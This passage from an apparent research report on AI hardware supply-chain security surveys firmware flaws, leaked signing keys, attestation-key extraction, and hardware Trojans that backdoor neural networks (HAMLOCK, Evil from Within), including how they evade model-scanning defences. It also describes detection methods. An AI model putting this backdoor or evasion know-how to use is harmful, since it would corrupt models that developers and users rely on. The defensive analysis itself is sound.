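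BMC flaws are common. Moore's presentation reports 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors. Moore also scanned about 130,000 management devices inside company networks, almost all of them BMCs. Attackers could have taken over 8.3% of them without a password using flaws that were already public, and 29.2% once the new findings were included. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product families, including those of Supermicro, Dell and HPE. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers had earlier found 18 flaws in BMC firmware for data centres and written nine working exploits.

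Buyers sometimes find these flaws too. Supermicro credits the security team of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI servers, with discovering a BMC flaw that could lead to "permanent compromise of the controller". The attacker again needs administrator access first. Supermicro's bulletin lists 23 affected boards.

### Keys that were not secret

Firmware signatures are only as trustworthy as the vendor's control of its private keys. In 2024 Binarly reported a failure of that control, which it named PKfail. AMI had given computer makers a test key for secure boot, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and expected them to replace it before selling their machines. Many didn't, and hundreds of models from several large manufacturers shipped with a test key as the master key for secure boot.

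According to Matrosov and Pagani, the private half of one such key had also been available for six months on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anyone who copied it could have signed boot software that the affected computers would accept as genuine. One person uploaded a file that should have been secret, and the manufacturers' release checks missed a key whose label warned against using it. Neither failure required an insider to intend harm.

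Ivanov found a similar mistake in the root of trust on Supermicro's X13SEM-F, which still used test keys to check some of its firmware in September 2025. Supermicro replied that additional code checked the firmware with its production keys, but that code was the signature check Binarly had just bypassed.

Thieves have also taken production keys. In 2023 criminals published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first code a computer runs. The matching information is in the hardware of machines already sold, so MSI could not simply issue a new key for them. Supermicro said in its *Security Center* that its own products were unaffected because of the way it generates and uses keys.

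Moore found another kind of exposed key on 13,669 management devices on the public internet. Their firmware, which anyone could download from the manufacturers, contained the private key that protects connections to the device. An attacker on the network could use one of these keys to impersonate the device and capture an administrator's password, though the keys do not sign firmware.

These cases show that several manufacturers handled keys carelessly. They are weaker evidence about the keys that matter most to an AI developer, such as those NVIDIA uses to sign accelerator firmware, because none of the leaks involved those keys. The leaks do weaken one assumption behind a two-person rule for signing, that nobody can sign outside the approved process. Once a copy of the key is outside the vendor's control, the rule no longer limits who can use it, and anyone with the file becomes a suspect,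 not just a few employees.

A buyer who relies on secure boot alone could not catch firmware signed with a leaked key, whereas attestation still could.

### Changing a model's answers through a server's network hardware

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could change an AI model's answers by tampering with the hardware it ran on. The researchers altered the model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

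The attack took less than a minute once two conditions were met. The attacker generally had to be on a network that could reach the server's BMC or its data processing unit (the more capable kind of network card described earlier), and somebody had to have switched off certain security settings. From the data processing unit, the researchers could then read and change code and data in the server's memory without the user noticing.

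Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, but an NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios "hypothetical". The spokesperson said that the industry already knew of everything in them and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them. He said the attack was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes the server's memory without going through the main processor.

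NVIDIA's reply and Eclypsium's findings are compatible. The usual protection against such attacks is a hardware unit that limits the memory each device can reach, and the attack needed a server without adequate limits. The importance of the result therefore depends on how many AI servers run with the protections off, which the demonstration did not measure. An administrator might, for example, turn them off for speed or never change a default that leaves them off.

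A vendor insider might create both conditions before delivery by altering the data processing unit's firmware and leaving the protections off. The buyer can address the second without trusting the vendor's staff by turning the protections on itself after installation, then having someone other than the installer confirm that a device cannot read memory it should not reach.

Finding the first part is harder. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField data processing unit as a security layer that keeps working and stays out of an attacker's reach even if the attacker controls the rest of the server. The same separation would hide an altered BlueField from security software running on the server. The buyer would have to request the unit's own attestation or read its firmware directly.

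The changed answers are worrying because the model still appeared to work, whereas accuracy collapsed in the Toronto experiment described earlier. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report as warning that a "subtle runtime change" could bias a model towards writing insecure code. That warning is a prediction, and such an attack would be harder to achieve than a wrong answer to one known question. A developer could look for such changes by putting the same questions to a copy of the model on another supplier's hardware, but those questions might not cover the few topics the attacker had chosen.

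### Copying attestation keys from the memory connection

Attestation depends on a key that never leaves the device. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the confidential computing protections in Intel and AMD processors, all of which required physical access to the server. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations.

TEE.fail, by a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was the most relevant to current AI servers because it worked on DDR5, the newer type of server memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers placed a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the team used the resulting patterns to work out secret keys.

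With an Intel attestation key, the team could sign a false report that software was running in a protected environment. The signature was genuine, so a verifier could not tell that the report was false. The team could also defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the main processor to protect the software that controls the GPU.

WireTap, from the same universities, extracted keys from Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University, used a device costing about $50 to get past memory protections on DDR4 servers from both Intel and AMD.

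Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said physical controls reduce the risk. A software update cannot easily solve the problem, because the encryption method is part of the processor. Later hardware could use a method that gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data, but it would be somewhat slower or use more memory.

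These replies leave protection to whoever has custody of the server. An attacker in an integrator's test area would need the machine switched on, control of its software, and time to fit and remove the device. A carrier with a sealed pallet would find that difficult, but a test technician or a repair contractor might not. Afterwards the server would contain no altered firmware and no extra part, so neither an acceptance inspection nor an attestation would reveal the attack. A custody record could at least list the people who had worked on the server.

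A stolen key does not by itself reveal what the genuine server is doing, so the thief has to persuade somebody to send data or a model to an impostor machine. A developer that keeps its servers in its own locked room is therefore at less risk than one that rents servers remotely and relies on attestation to decide where to send its weights. The vendor can also revoke the key's certificate if it learns of the theft.

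Physical access can defeat other protections too. In November 2026 a researcher called Kate reported writing fuses that NVIDIA had locked on its GA100 chip by briefly disturbing the power supply, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. This turned a cheap cryptocurrency mining card sold with 8 gigabytes of memory into an 80-gigabyte card that behaved much like an A100 accelerator. The attack did not target attestation, and the GA100 is older than the H100, but the result suggests that a dishonest supplier could pass off one product as a more expensive one. Kate's claim that the card was faster than an A100 rested on a single benchmark, and she had not fully tested error correction or the fast links between GPUs. A buyer should test the full range of functions on a suspect card.

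### Mistakes or back doors?

Every flaw in the Supermicro and AMI firmware could be an honest mistake, and nobody has produced evidence that any was deliberate. Back doors often leave signs of intent. Tipton's altered lottery code, for example, worked only on certain dates, which no programming error would explain. Supermicro's signature check had no such hidden condition. The company's three rounds of fixes are consistent with engineers blocking the specific example in each report without redesigning the check.

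Flaws are also too common to be a useful sign of sabotage. Matrosov and Pagani report that 98% of the 2025 releases in Binarly's collection of boot firmware contained at least one high-severity flaw. If an honest release has a 98% chance of containing such a flaw and a sabotaged one is certain to, finding one raises the odds of sabotage by only about 2%. Moore found the same missing check in three vendors' BMC code, which points to a common error, since a saboteur would have had to influence all three.

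The frequency of these flaws also helps insiders, because a back door disguised as a bug is less conspicuous among so many real ones, and a technician can use an existing flaw without planting anything. To tell a back door from a bug, investigators would need the vendor's records of who wrote and approved each line of code and what they said about it at the time. A vendor that keeps such records and has someone review changes to security checks could also have noticed when the September fix deleted January's work.

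Several of the finders have a commercial interest in these results. Binarly sells a system that searches firmware for flaws, and runZero, Moore's company, sells software that finds exposed devices. In *AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium advertises a service for checking AI servers and says that leading AI cloud providers use it. These interests affect how the finders describe the danger more than whether the flaws are real. Supermicro confirmed each of Binarly's findings, and Binarly published working examples that others can test. A Binarly press release goes further, warning that altered firmware could give attackers access to other customers' data and models. Binarly demonstrated the altered firmware, but nobody has reported a theft of data or models by this method.

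## Laboratory experiments with altered AI chips

A vendor can fix flawed firmware with an update, but not a flaw in a chip's circuits. Several research groups have tested what a hardware Trojan could do to a neural network, mostly in simulation or on reprogrammable chips. They made image classifiers give chosen wrong answers and arithmetic units wear out early. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that ran a large language model on an altered chip.

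### Changing a few weights inside the accelerator

A back door in a model makes it give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. These back doors are usually in the model's weights, where a buyer can search for them or notice that the file's hash has changed. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, left the model file clean and put the back door in the accelerator. They credit earlier researchers with the general idea of using Trojans against neural networks.

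The team altered a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. The Trojan replaced 30 weights of a traffic-sign classifier as the accelerator loaded them. When a stop sign carried the trigger, a patch covering about 6% of the image, the accelerator classified it as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about 94%, the same as that of an unaltered accelerator running the same compressed model. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuits 0.24% larger and caused no delay. A hash of the model file would still match, because the changed weights existed only inside the accelerator.

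The attacker needs access at two different times. First, the designer, a supplier of licensed blocks or the foundry has to insert the Trojan. It starts out empty because nobody knows yet which model the chip will run. Later, somebody has to copy the model from a device in use, work out which weights to change and load the changes into the Trojan. The researchers loaded the changes by reprogramming the chip. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive them, which the researchers did not build. Warnecke and colleagues think that nation-states and multinational companies could manage the whole attack, and that different people could alter the hardware and prepare the back door without knowing the details of each other's work.

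### HAMLOCK's two halves

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the back door between the model and the chip. They adjusted at most three neurons, the small units that make up a network, to become unusually active when an image contained a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The model still classifies that image correctly on an ordinary chip, but on the altered chip one small circuit detects the activity and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

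They tested the attack on three older image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The ranges below cover versions with one and three altered neurons.

| Dataset | Content | Triggered images misclassified as intended | Largest loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 97–100% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos in 10 classes | 94–100% | 1.8 points |
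| ImageNet | Photos in 1,000 classes | 93–100% | 2.8 points |

Without the altered circuits, the same models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images.

The researchers used commercial design software to estimate the size of the circuits in an old 45-nanometre process, and did not manufacture a chip. The extra circuits took up at most 0.10% of the accelerator's area. They raised power use by about 3.4% in the worst case, on a tiny accelerator that drew less than a milliwatt, and by 0.05% or less on the two larger designs.

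#### The defences that missed it

Two tools that look for tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the HAMLOCK models. Two others, IBD-PSC and TED, examine the model's internal activity to find triggered images. They caught 81% to 100% of the triggered images for an ordinary back door but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK. The attack still worked at least 89% of the time after retraining the model or removing inactive neurons.

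These results are less surprising given that the team ran all of these detection tools on the model without the altered chip, where it makes no mistakes for them to find. The team also tested the answers of the model and altered hardware together, but only with two of the tools, STRIP and BBCaL. Both did about as well as chance, but they also largely missed the ordinary back door, so their failure is weak evidence about HAMLOCK in particular.

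Amgain and colleagues argue that tests of the chip itself would also fail, because the extra circuits are smaller than the normal variation between chips. They did not run any such tests.

HAMLOCK assumes an attacker who works at a foundry or hardware design house and also has access to the model. In one scenario, the customer trains a model and hands it to the manufacturer, which alters it while preparing it for the chip. A large AI developer would normally load its own weights and could check their hash just before doing so. That check would expose HAMLOCK's changes to the model but would not detect the Trojan in *Evil from Within*.

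The circuits could also stay idle until the chip had run a set number of times, so an inspector who happened to use the right image before then would see nothing wrong.

### Arithmetic units that wear out early

A saboteur who only wants a chip to fail does not need to know anything about the model. The early-ageing attack in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* rewires existing connections in the chip's multipliers so that some of their transistors wear out faster. The circuit gradually slows, and once it is too slow for the chip's clock, it starts to return wrong results. The change adds no circuits, so measuring the chip's area would not reveal it.

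The whole experiment was a simulation using a 22-nanometre process. The simulated chips had a safety margin for four years of normal ageing, so the models' accuracy stayed roughly constant in the early years. After four years, it had fallen by an average of 51 percentage points for image classifiers and 26 for a model that classifies chemical compounds. BERT, an early language model, lost about 15 points. It was the only transformer in the study, the type of network used in today's large language models.

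BERT's smaller loss is not very reassuring. Its task was to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, which random guessing gets right about half the time, so it had much less accuracy to lose. The researchers expect larger losses on harder language tasks but did not test any.

The timing is also uncertain for AI data centres. Their chips run hot for long periods, which tends to speed up this kind of wear, but a developer might replace them before the errors became severe. The study modelled only one cause of ageing, and leading accelerators use much smaller transistors than the ones it simulated.

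### How far the results apply to data centre GPUs

| Experiment | Assumed attacker | Hardware | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evil from Within* | Designer, block supplier or foundry, plus someone with later access to the device | Real reprogrammable chip | Traffic-sign classifier |
| HAMLOCK | Foundry or design house with access to the model | Circuit estimates at 45 nanometres; no chip made | Three image classifiers |
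| Accelerated wear | Foundry or block supplier | Simulation at 22 nanometres | Image and chemical classifiers, BERT |

None of these experiments used a data centre GPU, and the models were small. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many. Developers spread a model of that size over several GPUs, and software divides each calculation among a GPU's many identical units. A Trojan built to find a few particular weights or neurons would have to find them again each time that division changed.

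Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their scope. For other chips that run many different models, they assume the attacker also controls the vendor's software and can send the relevant calculations to the altered circuits. An insider at a foundry would not normally have that control.

The Trojan's size is the only result that probably gets better for an attacker on a larger chip. HAMLOCK's circuits were the same size whichever model they attacked, and a data centre GPU is hundreds of times larger than the largest accelerator in that study, so the same circuits would take up a far smaller share of its area.

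#### Evidence from accidental faults

The best evidence about real data centre GPUs comes from research on accidental defects. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included NVIDIA engineers, simulated permanent defects using the H100's design files. The team recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results that the chip's own error checks would miss. They then reproduced such errors on one of 16 GPUs while training two versions of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights.

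Across 7,664 training runs, 57% to 76% produced a model about as good as normal, depending on the group. In the others, training crashed or the model got worse. Some runs looked healthy throughout but produced models that scored lower on tests of reading and reasoning.

Those percentages do not measure how often sabotage would fail. The defects were random, whereas a saboteur could choose the most harmful one. Training also averaged some results across all the GPUs, which diluted errors from a single faulty one. If a foundry insider altered the layout, every GPU would have the same defect, and averaging would help much less.

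Such sabotage could also pass for the ordinary hardware faults described earlier. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta's report of six interruptions from silent hardware errors in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one such error every week or two while training Gemini. A common safeguard is checking for invalid numbers, such as infinity. But *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% of the wrong values from simulated defects in a data centre GPU were invalid. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

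Defences against accidental errors may also help against sabotage. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a method that kept the training of two language models, with roughly 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, close to normal despite frequent errors that ruined the same training without it. The method has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

#### Back doors in language models

A targeted back door is much harder to transfer, because the attacker has to know which weights to change. Experiments on memory errors suggest that only a few changes may be needed. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work in which attackers flipped a few bits in a GPU's memory and made language models ignore their safety training. These attacks targeted genuine GPUs after delivery, and the GPUs used a different type of memory from leading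 data centre accelerators. The experiments do not show that a Trojan could find the right bits to change.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the HAMLOCK researchers, expects the method to work on language models running on custom or reprogrammable chips. He said in June 2026 that his group was developing such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. His prediction is informed, but he has an interest in the method, and he did not mention GPUs. Eclypsium has already changed a language model's answers through a server's network hardware without altering a chip, which is an easier route for an attacker.

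#### Checking one chip against another

A developer could look for wrong answers by rerunning some of its queries on other hardware. If it repeated a random 1% of queries and an attacker had used the trigger 100 times, the chance of repeating at least one triggered query would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The second set of chips would ideally come from a different foundry, so that the same insider could not have altered both.

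However, even unaltered chips can give different results for the same calculation. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, ran a calculation whose exact answer is 1 on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905, because they add the numbers in a different order and round differently. The team then used such differences to build image classifiers that gave different answers for a chosen image depending on the GPU. This worked more than 94% of the time for almost every pair of GPUs, all of them genuine. A disagreement between two chips could therefore come from an altered model, an altered chip or, when the two leading answers are nearly tied, ordinary rounding.

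## Experiments on detecting altered chips, boards and seals

Comparing two chips' outputs can miss a Trojan that stays idle, so researchers have also tried to find alterations by examining the hardware. Their methods compare an item with something the inspector trusts, such as a design file, a known-good sample or an earlier measurement. The trials described here used older chips, small circuit boards, shipping seals and one general-purpose server, but no AI accelerators.

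### Comparing a chip with its design file

"Red Team vs. Blue Team", published in 2023 by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, is one of the few trials with public data. It covered four chips that Moos had designed, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations. The researchers could not add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, his colleagues looked for differences between the files and the real chips without knowing what he had changed or where.

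Chips like these consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. The team destroyed each chip by removing material from its back, and took several thousand images of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the design file and compared each cell with another of the same type.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. It found all 16 changes that involved filler cells, which only occupy empty space. The three it missed were among the 24 that replaced one working cell with another, and all three were on the 28-nanometre chip.

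In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues analysed the same images with a different method. Their software locates the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averages up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. It flags a cell if the cell's dots fit another type better than the type named in the design file. The table covers only the 24 replaced cells, six on each chip.

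| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs of different cells with matching dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The newer method found every replaced cell, but it produced many more false alarms at 65 nanometres, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together because they fail for different reasons. Each chip had only six changes, and finding all six is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

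On a laptop, the computing and manual review took about five hours for the 90-nanometre chip and 26 for the 28-nanometre one. Most of the extra time went on finding vias in noisier images. These figures exclude preparing and photographing the chip, which needs specialised equipment and long operator hours. Dust is also a bigger problem on newer chips, since a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

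#### Cells that look the same

Puschner's team chose its replacement cells at random, but an insider could choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues found seven pairs of cells with different functions and matching dot patterns, five of them at 28 nanometres. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In the team's tests, both methods missed a large share of swaps within the five 28-nanometre pairs.

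They also showed that such swaps could do damage. In a design for a small open-source processor, two swaps at 28 nanometres or three at 65 gave every program the highest privileges. The team tested the altered processor only in simulation. A buyer who tested the permission checks would notice this simple version, and hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps.

The chip's designer can remove much of this risk by barring the nine cell types in the five matching pairs, which made the 28-nanometre design 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. A foundry insider could still insert a barred cell, but the design would no longer contain a look-alike for it to replace. An AI developer cannot make this change itself but could ask the chip designer to.

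Microscope images can also miss changes to doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult to do across a whole chip.

Leading accelerators are several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become still harder to distinguish because denser layouts leave less room for variety. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on four cell libraries, and the 90-nanometre library had one matching pair while the newer 65-nanometre library had none.

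One clean chip does not always mean the whole batch is clean. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask, the stencil for printing circuits, to alter only some of the chips. Destructively inspecting a few samples would then probably miss the Trojan. A second mask would be expensive for a modern accelerator and difficult for one employee to hide, so this threat is more plausible from a complicit foundry than from a lone insider.

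### Measuring power use and emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions change with the calculations it performs. Side-channel testing records these signals while the chip runs a fixed task and compares them with signals from genuine chips. The test leaves the chip intact and needs no design file, but it does require chips known to be genuine.

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested whether machine learning could detect altered firmware from the power use of a microcontroller, a small chip used in devices such as drones. They trained a neural network on 1,600 power recordings of genuine firmware performing encryption, and used 400 more to set the alarm threshold. They then altered the firmware in four ways, first together and then one at a time.

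| Change to the firmware | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra calculation triggered by a rare input | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in the output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that the test never used | 0% | 0% |

The test missed the hidden command because it never ran that code. The detector flagged none of the recordings at the looser threshold, while random guessing would have flagged about 5%, so the result was worse than chance, although Thummala and colleagues describe it as no better than chance. The recordings may therefore have differed for a reason unrelated to the hidden command. If so, the same problem could have inflated the other results.

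The paper presents its percentages as shares of devices, but every recording came from one microcontroller in one session. The experiment therefore did not test whether the network could tell tampering from ordinary variation between chips. It also altered firmware, not circuits, so it provides little evidence about hardware Trojans.

Its advantage is speed. Collecting 2,000 recordings took minutes and training took tens of minutes, while Thummala and colleagues estimate that X-ray or destructive analysis takes hours to days per part. The network works only for one chip model and one task, and a firmware update may require retraining. A buyer of AI accelerators might have to retrain it often, because their firmware changes regularly.

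Size is the bigger obstacle for accelerators. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that side-channel analysis can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. HAMLOCK's extra circuits would take up less than one part in 100,000 of a data centre GPU. Measurement has probably improved since 2015, but it would still have to detect the Trojan's effect in a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

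Some newer work tries to detect Trojans without genuine chips for comparison. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) looks for separate groups within the electromagnetic recordings themselves. In tests on encryption circuits with four different Trojans, it reports a clear separation between Trojan-free operation and operation with the Trojan active. The method therefore depends on the Trojan activating during the test, and an insider would design it not to.

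### Inspecting and fingerprinting circuit boards

Cameras can reveal an added or missing part on a board's surface, and X-rays can show some structures hidden underneath. Both methods depend on images of a genuine board or its layout. Thummala and colleagues warn that without these references, inspection becomes subjective and prone to error. They give no detection rates for either method. An inspector would also have to open a server to photograph its board. A dishonest worker can remove or copy the markings on a chip.

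Electrical fingerprinting measures the whole board at once. The parts on a board share its power wiring, so adding, removing or replacing one slightly changes the wiring's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured the impedance at many frequencies with the board switched off and compared the resulting curve with those of genuine boards.

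The first trial used four copies of a simple board with three Trojans that could be connected or disconnected. The second used five genuine and five altered copies of the Arduino Due, a small commercial board, with three added circuits on the altered ones. The method detected every altered board in both trials and raised no false alarms. It also distinguished genuine boards from ones fitted with recycled processors.

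A malicious chip of the kind Bloomberg described would normally draw power from the server's board, so this method looks well suited to finding one. But the Arduino trial included only five genuine boards, and zero false alarms from five is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%. Zhu and colleagues also tested much simpler boards than an AI server's, with up to six layers and hundreds of components, and often measured only one of several power circuits. A small single-board computer they describe has 17 such circuits, and they recommend measuring more than one to avoid blind spots.

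The special probes cost about $20 each, but they connect to a vector network analyser, a laboratory instrument. The comparison also has to allow for legitimate changes, such as a manufacturer buying the same component from two suppliers. A difference shows that the board is unusual, but not which part caused it or whether anyone meant harm. The method does not cover Trojans inside chips.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) compares a board with a computer simulation instead of a genuine board. The researchers measured one board with six different numbers of capacitors, small parts that steady the voltage, and compared each measurement with six simulations. Five measurements matched the correct simulation best, but the one taken with seven capacitors was closer to the simulation with five. The simulations used approximate values for the parts, and according to the paper, even suppliers may not know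 the exact ones. The method also needs the board's design, which a server buyer rarely has.

### How easily people defeated seals

A seal should show whether someone has opened a package. Defeating a seal means opening it, then restoring or replacing it without the inspector noticing. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes tests of 244 seal designs at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The designs ranged from plastic straps to electronic seals, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. Johnston's team defeated all 244 with tools and skills available to almost anyone.

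| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attempt | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attempt | $0.62 | $0.05 |
| Time to devise a successful method | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) counts only the time spent at the container as the time to defeat a seal. Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. The talk gives the median cost of a later attempt as 9 cents, not 5, which makes no practical difference. Price was little guide to quality, since an extra dollar per seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the defeat time.

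These tests measured what a practised team could do, so they don't show how often inspectors catch ordinary thieves. They are also about two decades old, and some current seal designs may be better. But an insider in a shipping department may be better placed than Johnston's team, because the insider could get unused seals and alter the contents before anyone seals the package.

Johnston estimates that about 60% of his team's methods of defeating seals have simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30% have more complicated ones. Many of these countermeasures change the procedure rather than the seal, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare side by side and destroying used seals so that nobody can take parts from them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), an earlier report on the tests, found that users almost never made such changes.

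Expertise alone does not seem to be enough to spot tampering. At a conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify food and drug packages that a student had opened, and the experts did no better than guessing. Consumer packaging is flimsier than a freight seal, but the result is a reason to train receiving clerks on examples of the exact seals they will inspect.

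Johnston's team also built another kind of seal that stores a secret code when someone sets it and erases the code when the container opens. The inspector asks for the code, so a copy of the seal's casing is useless without it. With a two-byte code, an intruder has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing correctly. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. The code can also be used to confirm that the inspector did the check, since an inspector who skipped it would be unlikely to report the right code. But a vendor insider who sets the seal could learn the code and reproduce it, so the buyer might want its own representative to set the seal.

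### Enclosures that detect tampering

A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, whereas an active enclosure monitors the equipment continuously and can erase its keys when it detects an intrusion. Some security modules use a mesh of fine conductors, and cutting through it breaks the circuit. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, note that these meshes are costly and difficult to make, and that nobody can open and reseal them. That is a serious drawback for an AI server, which technicians have to open for repairs.

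Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and measured the radio signal between them, which changes when an object enters the case. In an empty case, they could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres wide once it was 16 millimetres inside.

They then tested a working Dell server for ten days, using a robot to insert a needle 1 millimetre wide to a depth of 40 millimetres. The server's workload alternated between idle and full about every three hours, which changed its temperature and fan speeds. These ordinary changes also disturbed the signal, so the team ignored the 30% of frequencies that had varied most during a trial period. The method then detected the needle nearly all the time, but it would have missed the needle at some moments, when the readings with and without it overlapped.

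The ten-day test also used only 117 of the 170 possible needle entry points, those in the region that the antennas covered well. A more complete system would need more antennas. The method was weak within about a centimetre of the case's walls, and the researchers expected the underside of the server's main board to be vulnerable.

Commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each could replace the laboratory equipment, with some loss of accuracy. The larger difficulty in shipping is keeping the sensor powered. Staat and colleagues say that a loss of power must count as tampering, because someone could have altered the sensor while it was off. A server delayed in customs would therefore need a battery that outlasted the delay, or it would arrive with its alarm triggered and perhaps its keys erased.

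These enclosures are far from able to protect an accelerator against a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against physical attack by well-resourced opponents as an open challenge for AI hardware.

### From a laboratory to a delivery of thousands

Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 accelerators, ten of which contain a change that a power test could detect. If the test performed as well as it did on the microcontroller, with 93.2% detection and 1% false alarms, it would flag about nine altered accelerators and 100 genuine ones. Only about one in twelve flagged accelerators would be altered. A laboratory would have to examine more than 100 expensive chips, probably destroying them.

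Microscope inspection would also produce false alarms. Puschner's team had about one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, an inspector would have to review more than 300,000 suspicious cells in a chip with a billion cells. Better images would reduce that number, but the inspector would still have to photograph a chip far larger than any in the trial, with finer features.

| Method | What it needs | Important blind spots | Realistic use on this delivery |
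|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | Design file; destroys the chip | Look-alike cells, doping | A few chips, with the designer's help |
| Power and emissions | Usually genuine chips | Small or idle Trojans | Many chips, if trials on accelerators succeed |
| Board fingerprinting | Genuine boards or a full design | Changes inside chips | A random sample |
| Seal inspection | A genuine seal | Changes before sealing | Every pallet |
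| Radio sensing | Constant power and an earlier measurement | Changes before that measurement | Only if the vendor builds it in |

Seal inspection is weak but quick enough to do on every pallet. The delivery in the earlier custody example, with four servers and two seals per pallet, would have 626 seals. Comparing each with a genuine seal for two minutes would take about 21 hours. More expensive checks have to rely on samples, which, by the sampling formula, are unlikely to find altered units if there are only a few.

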